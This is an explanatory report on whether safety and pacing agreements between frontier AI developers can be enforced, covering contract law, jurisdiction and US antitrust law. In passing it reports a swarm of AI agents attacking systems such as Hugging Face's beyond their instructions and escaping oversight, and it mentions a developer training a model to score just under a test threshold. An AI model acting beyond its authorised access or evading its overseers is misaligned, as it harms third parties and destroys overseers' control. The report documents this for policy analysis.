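# How Legal Jurisdiction Affects the Enforceability of Safety Agreements Between AI Developers

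## What safety agreements between AI developers promise, and what it takes to enforce one

A safety agreement between AI developers is a promise between competing companies about what they will test, what they will tell each other, which standards they will meet, or how fast they will develop AI. The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the most capable level. In the United States, they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk heads. In China, they include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

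Most of the safety promises these companies made before 2026 were to the public, and each company wrote its own and could rewrite them. A promise to a rival is legally different because the rival might sue over a breach. A customer or a competition authority might also sue over the promise itself, on the ground that competitors should not settle such matters between them. Which of these happens, and whether a win in court has any practical effect, depends heavily on where the companies are. Two developers in San Francisco answer to the same courts, but one in San Francisco and one in Hangzhou answer to different courts, and no court sits above both to hear a dispute between private companies.

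### Why a developer waits only if its rivals do

Suppose developers A and B each have a new model ready, and each model would be safer after six months of outside testing. They compete for customers worth 10 in total (in billions of dollars, say; the numbers are invented). If both release at the same time, whether now or in six months, they get 5 each. If only one releases now, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each untested release also brings an expected cost of 2 to each developer, whichever one released the model, because a serious accident would mean damage, lawsuits and a political crackdown on the whole industry.

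| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A releases now | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A gets 5 by waiting and 6 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by releasing. So A gains 1 by releasing now whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both release and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by waiting. Economists call this a collective action problem, and its two-player form a prisoner's dilemma.

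Suppose a contract requires a developer that releases early to pay the other 3. Releasing early while B waits would then leave A with only 3, compared with 5 for waiting, so A waits as long as it expects to have to pay. If B has only a one-in-ten chance of collecting, A's expected payment falls to 0.3 and releasing early is worth it again. Jurisdiction matters because the chance of collecting depends largely on where the parties and their assets are located.

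The result depends on how much a head start is worth. If the early release had won 6 of the 10 customers instead of 8, the gain of 1 would not have covered the cost of 2, and both developers would have waited without a contract. People in the industry seem to think a head start is worth a lot in practice. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberate pacing. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They are well placed to describe the pressure, though the people who signed are presumably those it troubles most.

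Two developers are also too few, because both can keep their promises and still lose customers to a third that promised nothing.

### Four kinds of promise

Promises between developers run from mild to strict, and the strict ones cost a company more of its commercial lead.

Sharing information is the least demanding commitment. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were pooling data through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The data concerned adversarial distillation, in which a competitor extracts large numbers of answers from a strong model and trains a cheaper one on them. Because the three companies were protecting their own products, this is weak evidence that they would also share information that hurts them, such as a near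 miss with one of their own models.

Testing each other's models requires more of developers, because a company has to give a rival access and accept the consequences of what the rival finds. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, so a bad result could embarrass a company but not delay a launch. Both published results that August.

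Common standards commit every member to the same tests or the same reporting rules. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modeled on FINRA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA is the private body that licenses and disciplines American stockbrokers. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the plan, lists the authority's intended work: support for outside testing before a model's release, rules for reporting safety incidents, details of how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and a system for accrediting auditors. The planners had not decided who would be a member, and they expected the first round of evaluations to leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models.

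The comparison with FINRA is incomplete because FINRA gets its force from American law, which obliges most brokers to join, and from supervision by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The three AI companies planned to operate without government oversight and hoped to launch their group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Under that plan, a member that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

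The strictest promise is pacing, in which developers agree to limit how fast they build or release more capable models. Its extreme form is a pause, in which they stop for a time. Only pacing directly requires a developer to give up the head start in the example above. It is also the promise most exposed to competition law. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that some legal experts regard a coordinated pause as a possible "output restriction", an agreement between competitors to supply less than they otherwise would.

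### The proposals of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay taking up a call for pacing that employees had made in a petition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. First, progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the open-source platform Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

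Amodei's plan has three steps. Under the step he calls embedded evaluators, each company would give a team of independent inspectors ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Under democratic coordination, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some forms of this are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Under global coordination, the United States and other democratic governments would try, as far as possible, to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, taking into account how hard compliance is to verify.

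The essay separates coordination among democracies, which companies would agree on, from global coordination that includes China, which governments would agree on. The plan's outline does not have Anthropic signing anything with a Chinese developer. The two levels still depend on each other. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead Chinese ones, because otherwise projects whose pace nobody is limiting would pull ahead. By this reasoning, a six-month wait requires a lead of more than six months.

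It also makes sense that Anthropic acted alone on evaluators but not on speed. Admitting inspectors means giving up some privacy and staff time, whereas slowing down means falling behind competitors. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

The replies came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Early in the afternoon, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. Only Altman added a commitment that an outsider could later check. In a post reproduced in *Sam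 Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), he said OpenAI would also commit to evaluators with employee-like access. In the replies Berkowitz quotes, none of the three named a speed, a date or a consequence for going too fast.

The companies had begun to cooperate before the essay. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, which is official permission for cooperation that competition law might otherwise prohibit (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the same day that the companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Three days later four consumers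 sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the alleged slowdown pact (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

Not every developer wants to join such an agreement. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, likened the idea to the oil producers' cartel and judged that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, does not want to take part. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. OpenAI holds that companies should not have the final say, and its *a blueprint for a federal framework* leaves decisions about pace to democratic processes rather than to any one laboratory.

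By November the plan had changed slightly. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, a step the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had meanwhile encouraged across the industry. The September outline had companies leading democratic coordination, but he now described it as joint work by governments and industry and offered principles for legislation. He may have concluded that an agreement between companies would not hold up by itself.

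### What jurisdiction means, and why an enforceable promise may not be a credible one

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three separate powers, which American lawyers call the powers to prescribe, adjudicate and enforce. A state can have one without the others.

A state prescribes when it makes rules for people. The United States can forbid a Chinese developer to sell a dangerous model to American customers, even if the developer has no office there. A state adjudicates when its courts decide a dispute. A court in California can hear a claim against that same developer if the developer does enough business in California or agreed in a contract to accept the court's authority. A state enforces when its officials carry out the decision by freezing a bank account, seizing equipment or arresting someone who defies an order.

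A state can generally enforce its law only within its own territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose from a collision at sea between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it. The court left states much freer to make rules and hear cases about events abroad. An American court can therefore rule against a Chinese company but be unable to seize anything the company owns in China. Unless Chinese courts agree to help, the winner has to look for assets elsewhere. Enforcement depends more on where a company's money and equipment are than on its nationality, so an American court could more easily enforce a ruling against a Chinese developer with a large data centre in Virginia than against a European one with nothing in the United States.

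An agreement is enforceable if a court or arbitrator (a private judge whom the parties have chosen) would uphold it, and if somebody could carry out the decision against the party that broke it. It is credible if the parties are likely to keep it, for legal or other reasons. Enforceable agreements are often credible, but not always. If the contract in the payoff example capped the payment for an early release at 0.5, B could sue, win and collect every time, but A would still release early because the head start is worth 1. A may also keep a promise that no court would uphold if it expects B to respond to an early release with repeated early releases of its own.

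Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedding evaluators in AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that supervisors sit inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that inspectors without that backing will end up working for the company in spirit and eventually on its payroll. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. His point about banks is strong, since a company that admits inspectors voluntarily can usually remove them. The Enron comparison helps him less, because American securities law already required Enron to have an outside audit, and the audit failed anyway. Legal force would make inspection harder to escape, but it would not by itself make the inspectors independent.

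### One promise in three versions

In a hypothetical contract, developers A and B each promise to delay releasing any model that crosses an agreed capability threshold until an independent evaluator clears it. The delay lasts at most six months, after which the developer may release the model without clearance.

The contract contains something of all four kinds of promise. The threshold is a common standard, though a contested one, because the leading laboratories still disagree about how to measure capability. The evaluator does the testing, each developer has to tell the other when a model crosses the threshold, and the wait is a form of pacing. The wait only delays release to customers, so a developer could meanwhile use the model internally to build the next one. That is what worries Amodei, but a ban on internal use would be much harder to check.

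A is an American company in all three versions. In the domestic version, B is also American, and both companies have their staff, data centres and bank accounts mostly in the United States. In the allied version, B has its headquarters and most of its assets in the European Union and sells to American customers through a subsidiary. In the US–China version, nearly all of B's assets and staff are in China. The domestic and allied versions fit within what Amodei calls democratic coordination. The US–China version goes beyond his plan because it is a contract between companies, whereas he proposes negotiations between governments. It is included to show what private law can do without government backing.

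Suppose that B releases a model in the second month without clearance, and A wants to enforce the agreement. Did B make a binding promise, or did it only announce an intention? If the promise was binding, was it lawful, or is it void under American antitrust law? Could the companies have obtained permission beforehand, and would competition authorities in Europe, Britain and China take the same view as those in Washington? Which country's law governs the contract, and which court or arbitrator decides? Can A prove that the model crossed the threshold when the evidence is on B's servers? What would B have to pay or stop doing, and could anyone force it to comply? If no court will help, A has to rely on whatever else keeps companies to their word, and earlier industry agreements and illegal cartels provide a good deal of evidence about what does. Governments could also write the same duty into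 their own laws, so that A no longer depends on the contract. Each answer may differ between the domestic, allied and US–China versions, and all of them are needed to judge whether A should trust an American B more than a Chinese one.

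## Decide whether the promise is legally binding

If A complains that B released its model in the second month, B's easiest defence is that it never promised A anything and only announced a plan. A court would judge that by what the companies wrote and did, not by what their executives privately meant. Informal documents can be binding. In 1984 the owners of Getty Oil announced an "agreement in principle" with Pennzoil, then sold to Texaco. A Texas jury, applying New York law, found that the agreement with Pennzoil was already binding and ordered Texaco to pay $10.5 billion for interfering with it. Texaco later settled for $3 billion.

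### What turns a statement into a contract

An American court looks for an offer and an acceptance, meaning that one company proposes terms and the other agrees to them. Six companies that announce similar policies on the same day have not made or accepted an offer. The terms must also be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them and what the remedy should be. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" fails because the judge would have to invent the standard.

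Common-law systems, such as those of the United States and England, also require consideration, which means each side must give something in exchange for the other's promise. A promise can itself be consideration, so A's promise to wait is consideration for B's. But a promise that a company may drop whenever it likes is "illusory" and does not count as consideration.

Whether the parties intended to be legally bound matters mostly when one of them denies it. English courts presume that companies making a commercial deal intend it to be binding, while American courts do not require a positive intention to be bound. Both respect a clear statement that a deal is not meant to be binding. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), a New York firm sued its English paper supplier over a deal in which the companies had only "honourably" pledged themselves and had excluded the courts of both countries.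 The House of Lords held that the arrangement was not legally binding, although each order the supplier had accepted under it was a contract.

French, German and Chinese law do not require consideration, so in principle B's promise to wait could bind B even if A promised nothing back, as long as A accepted. French courts have also been more willing than English ones to treat moral commitments as legally binding. In 2007 France's Cour de cassation held that the clothing chain Camaïeu was legally bound by its moral undertaking not to copy a competitor's products.

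Under China's Civil Code, an offer must be specific and show that the company making it will be bound once the other side accepts. In 2023, the Supreme People's Court told judges to generally find that a contract exists if they can identify the parties, the subject matter and the quantity. That test suits sales of goods better than a promise to wait. A letter of intent that expresses only a wish to do business is not binding.

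So a signed exchange of definite promises would be a contract whether the developers are in the same country, in allied countries, or in the US and China. The legal system matters more when the promise is vague, one-sided or "moral", as most of the promises AI developers have signed so far are.

American law offers another way to enforce one-sided promises. If A held back its own model because B had publicly pledged to wait, A could argue that it reasonably relied on the pledge and that only enforcement would prevent injustice. That argument would be hard to win if B had labelled the pledge voluntary.

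### What the companies have actually signed

On 29 September 2026, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. It describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

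News reports differ on whether the accord says "must" or "should", a difference that would matter to a court. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) says companies "must" set up these layers, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the wording as "should", which is advisory. The strongest wording comes at the end of the accord, where the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

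Even that sentence probably creates no contract. The signatories also wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", so each was describing its own conduct rather than promising anything to the others. They added that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later, which implies that they did not think they were making law now. Trump's phrase to reporters, "morally binding", resembles the honour clause in *Rose and Frank*. He also called the document "a constitution", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei describes Anthropic's own promise to admit embedded evaluators as voluntary and unilateral, so Anthropic owes it to nobody under contract law.

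On 3 December the companies gave the White House dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each has agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026: form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

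The dates make the accord more definite, since anyone can check on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. The accord also specifies that the auditor should assess whether the company's controls are working as intended. But it sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the pledges are still voluntary.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each undertook to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below them. This promise to pause is close to illusory, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

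Zhipu AI of Beijing was an original signatory, and four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. About a dozen of the 20 companies published one by then or soon after, but Zhipu did not. xAI produced a draft on time and a final version six months later. The commitments gave no one a right to complain about late or missing frameworks.

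China's AI Industry Alliance, which works under the industry ministry, published safety commitments in December 2024 that seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu. They promised to maintain safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models. The Alliance issued an expanded version in July 2025. These are also promises to the general public, and an American developer could not sue on them in a Chinese court. A signatory that ignored them would have more to fear from the ministry, though the ministry would have to use some other legal power to punish it.

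### Who can enforce a promise made to the public

A promise that is not a contract can still have legal force if the company uses it to reassure customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them. It can usually fine a company only for violating an earlier FTC order. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

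Deception law is more effective against false statements than against broken promises. A company lies if it says "an outside evaluator tests every model" when nobody does, but not if it says "we will wait six months," means it, and later changes its mind.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force working with the companies on the accord. In July 2026, the FTC proposed that it may be deceptive for companies to "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Critics dispute that theory, but the proposal shows that deception law can also be used against a company that changes its models for a regulator.

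States also have their own unfair competition laws. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. If Bonta wins on the misleading statements, developers in California will face more risk when they neglect any safety claim they have published.

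California's SB 53 (2025) also covers this kind of promise. It requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The legislature noted that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the law partly turns the Seoul practice into a duty. A developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under section 22757.15 of the state's Business and Professions Code, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains.

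New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. It gives private parties no right to sue (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta refused, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The European Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, not the code, so refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from the Act.

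| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act (deception) | FTC | Usually none at first, then over $50,000 per violation of an order | In force; statements to American consumers |
| California unfair competition law | Attorney General and other public prosecutors; private plaintiffs who lost money can seek injunctions and repayment | $2,500 per violation | In force; conduct linked to California |
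| SB 53 | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; conduct linked to California |
| RAISE Act | New York Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027; models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| EU AI Act, with the code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026; models on the EU market |

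If A and B each wrote the six-month delay into their SB 53 frameworks, California could fine B for releasing early, which would give the delay some legal force without a contract. But the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, and the head start in the earlier payoff example was worth $1 billion. The European maximum is $900 million for a company with sales of $30 billion.

A itself could do only a little under these laws. The American Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor whose false advertising cost it sales, and German and Chinese unfair competition laws also let competitors sue. EU consumer rules treat it as misleading for a company to advertise that it follows a code of conduct while breaking a firm and verifiable commitment in it. These suits are about what B tells customers, so A might stop B from advertising its model as independently cleared, but it could not make B wait.

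Each law also has limited reach. In the allied version, B sells in both Europe and the United States, so regulators in both places can reach it. In the US–China version, a developer that releases its model only in China falls outside all five laws in the table. The American state laws also might not last. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposed overriding state AI laws, though this was still a proposal in July.

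### From a pledge to a clause

The Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds leaves a judge to ask whose thresholds, who measures, and what counts as deploying. A and B could replace it with this (the numbers are invented):

> 1. A and B make these promises in exchange for each other's and intend them to be legally binding.
> 2. Each developer will give the Evaluator every new model at least 14 days before release, so that the Evaluator can run the test in Schedule 1.
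> 3. If a model scores 70 or more on that test, its developer will not release it until the Evaluator confirms in writing that it has passed the tests in Schedule 2, or until 180 days after the Evaluator received it, whichever comes first.
> 4. "Release" means giving anyone outside the developer access to the model or its weights, except the Evaluator or a government body that is testing it.
> 5. The Evaluator is the organisation named in Schedule 3 or, if it cannot act, the substitute named there.
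> 6. Only a document signed by both developers can change these terms or the schedules.

The opening line supplies the intention to be bound and the exchange. The last line stops either side from changing the threshold alone, a power that made the Seoul version nearly illusory. A has to show when B gave the model to the Evaluator, what it scored, whether the Evaluator cleared it and when B released it, so no judge has to decide whether the model is dangerous. In the US–China version, the parties should also say whether the English or the Chinese text prevails, and B should stamp the contract with its registered company seal.

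The score is the clause's weak point, because B could train a model to get 69. American, French, German and Chinese law all require parties to perform a contract in good faith, so A could argue that B had breached that duty. English law has no such general duty, so A would want an express ban on gaming the test. The clause is also a written agreement between competitors to hold back a product, and a court will not enforce it if competition law forbids it.

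## Test the promise against United States antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels since 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has interpreted it as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

The delay clause has to pass this test in all three versions. American courts apply the Act to a deal with a foreign company if the deal has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce, and A would be withholding its model from American customers. If A's partner is in Paris or Hangzhou, another country's competition law also applies.

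### Did the companies agree?

A company may slow down on its own for any reason. Section 1 applies only when separate companies act together, which is much easier to prove than a contract. Courts look for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", which can be as little as a nod. An honour clause doesn't help, because Section 1 also covers agreements that the parties never expected a court to enforce, such as price-fixing deals. A promise between two developers can therefore be too loose for one developer to sue the other for breaking it, but firm enough for customers to sue over.

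A public invitation to act together can help prove an illegal agreement. In the 1930s the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. He asked them to stop letting cheaper cinemas show their best films for under 25 cents or in double bills. The distributors largely complied, though nobody proved that they had discussed it with each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy because they had taken part "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited". An essay that calls on rivals to slow down together is uncomfortably similar to that letter.

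But the distributors had also changed their conduct in a way that would have cost any one of them money if the others had not followed. Similar behaviour alone is not enough to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Court threw out a complaint that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of each other's territories, because each had its own reasons not to expand. Nobody has to infer an agreement between A and B, because they signed a contract whose opening line records that each promise was given in exchange for the other.

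### How closely a court would look

Courts apply the per se rule to a few kinds of agreement, such as those that fix prices, divide up customers, or restrict output, and condemn them without considering justifications. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause is, in form, a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and that a court could condemn it per se.

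The payoff example supports this argument. The developers need a contract only because they would otherwise release immediately, and a customer could use that as proof that competition would have delivered the models sooner.

Felstead relies on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court remarked that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se. But the Court did not apply the per se rule in that case, because colleges cannot stage a football season without agreeing on some rules. It instead used the rule of reason, which weighs harms against benefits to competition, and still struck down the NCAA's limits on televised games.

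A and B could ask for the same treatment by pointing to the testing. Competitors may limit competition between themselves if a legitimate joint project reasonably needs the limit, which lawyers call an ancillary restraint. Here the project is shared evaluation, and the delay gives the Evaluator time to work. But this justifies only as much delay as the tests require. If the tests take three weeks and the developers wait six months, the rest of the delay needs a different justification.

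Product standards are a better comparison. An electrical code keeps some products off the market, and rival manufacturers often help to write it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court acknowledged that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or sell certain products. But it said courts usually apply the rule of reason, since a standard can help buyers if the people who write it follow fair procedures. Allied Tube had not followed them, and it lost the case. It and other makers of steel conduit had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with 230 recruits to vote down a rival plastic product.

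A judge would probably apply the rule of reason to the delay clause, though no American court has decided such a case. The clause resembles a standard because each developer's wait depends on its own model's score and ends when the Evaluator clears the model, but it also resembles a cartel because the two companies that chose the threshold profit from less competition. A flat promise by both companies to release nothing for six months would more likely fall under the per se rule.

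Under the rule of reason, the customers suing must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The developers then have to show that it benefits competition, and the customers can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If A and B have a third of the market between them and everyone else keeps releasing models, customers can switch and the harm is small. But the delay also does little for safety, because people can use the other developers' models. If more developers join, the agreement does more for safety but is harder to defend, because customers have fewer alternatives.

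Milder promises carry less antitrust risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, sharing incident reports and pooling computing power alongside pauses. Courts normally judge these milder forms of cooperation by their effects, so the risk depends on what information the companies exchange. A launch date reveals a company's competitive plans, while a warning about a new way to get round a model's safeguards does not. Under the delay clause, B hands each model to the Evaluator at least 14 days before release, so if the Evaluator told A about the handover, A would learn when B planned to launch. The Evaluator should keep the timing to itself, although that makes it harder for A to notice a breach.

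### Four ways to organise a pause

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, is the most developed proposal for a joint pause. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are told and pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger has been studied and the models meet safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four designs, which differ in what makes developers comply.

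| Design | What makes a developer pause | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, if each developer really decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A promise to the other developers | High, possibly per se illegal |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | Lower, but still serious |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Very low |

Voluntary pausing is safe under antitrust law because there is no agreement. It is also weak, for the reason shown in the payoff example. If developers start checking with each other before they pause, they lose the legal advantage too.

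Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement goes further than the clause between A and B, under which a high score for B's model does not restrict A's. A failure by one developer stops work at its competitors, even on models that nobody has found to be dangerous. That is much closer to a joint cut in output. A lawyer would also prefer the clause because it restricts only release and expires after 180 days.

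With a mutual auditor, no developer promises anything to another. Felstead finds this more defensible, but objects that one company's failed test still suppresses another's output. Separate agreements with a third party can also amount to an agreement among competitors. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one by one, to sell less to discount warehouse clubs, and each agreed on the understanding that its rivals would too. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the toy makers had in effect agreed with each other. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 essay, which Felstead quotes, that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several contracts with one auditor, each signed on that condition, would be open to the same finding.

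A legal requirement removes most of the antitrust risk, because obeying a statute is not conspiring. Some evidence suggests that a promise to a government also helps. After Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen each accepted California's terms on car emissions in 2019, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and closed it a few months later without bringing a case.

Even a foreign government's order can protect a company from antitrust liability. In 2013 a New York jury found that Chinese vitamin C makers had conspired to raise prices and limit supply, which led to a judgment of about $147 million. In 2021 an appeals court ordered the case dismissed because Chinese law had required what they did. In the US–China version, B might therefore have a defence if Beijing ordered it to wait, but A would not, because no government had ordered it to do anything.

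Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also prove it exists. Commitment, notice to the other developers, verification and penalties for cheating all make a developer more likely to wait, and a plaintiff can cite each as a term of the illegal agreement. The opening line of the delay clause gives A a contract, but it also helps prove the agreement. Removing it would weaken A's claim against B and only slightly improve A's defence against customers, since the emails and the matching delays would still be there.

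This difficulty is worse under the per se rule than under the rule of reason, which lets the companies justify their agreement. A written agreement with a threshold, an outside judge and an end date helps them show that they restricted competition no more than necessary. Agreeing to the same delay in secret would make them look like a cartel.

### Does safety count as an excuse?

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider that argument, even under the rule of reason, and called it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, and that an industry that thinks competition is bad for the public must make that case to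 Congress. It added that making exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal" of the Act.

This weakens A and B's case, because they are making the engineers' argument with higher stakes: competition makes companies cut corners, and people get hurt. But the Court also accepted that ethical rules may "regulate and promote" competition, and a rule that helps buyers tell good work from bad could qualify. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court took that possibility seriously for limits on dentists' advertising, since patients find it hard to judge a dentist's claims. Customers find it at least as hard to judge whether an AI model is safe.

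The carmakers' case shows why courts are wary of companies that cooperate in the public interest. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had been sharing patents and research on pollution controls since the 1950s. The government alleged that they used this cooperation to avoid competing over the technology and agreed to install devices only on a common date, so that none would have to spend money catching up with a rival's cleaner cars. The companies settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing, under a consent decree that barred them from restraining each other's work on the controls.

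A consent decree is a settlement, so it does not bind later courts. The facts also differ because the carmakers were accused of holding back safety equipment, whereas A and B would hold back the dangerous product until the safety work was done. The decree is still useful for asking whether an agreement leaves anyone a reason to be first with better safeguards. Unlike a fixed-length pause, the delay clause leaves such a reason, because a developer that satisfies the Evaluator in three weeks may release then.

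The best argument that frontier AI is different is that it can hurt people who didn't buy it. Competition gives buyers what they will pay for, and someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot pays nothing extra to protect strangers. Felstead makes a version of this argument, suggesting that a court might be more charitable to monitored pauses triggered by a failed test because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But smog and collapsing bridges also hurt strangers, and the courts made no exception for them.

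A and B would do better to argue in terms of competition. Customers cannot inspect a model, so independent clearance lets them compare products on safety, which gives developers a reason to compete on it. And if a serious accident would make governments shut the industry down, a six-month delay that helped prevent one could mean more AI services over ten years. A court would want evidence for both claims, and essays by chief executives about their concerns would not be enough.

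The customers would reply that the Evaluator could publish the scores and let people choose, or that A could wait on its own. A could truthfully answer that it would lose business by waiting alone, but any member of a cartel can say the same. The argument has a fair chance of succeeding for a short wait tied to a test, but it looks weak for a general limit on the pace of development, which is closer to what Amodei wants democracies to agree on.

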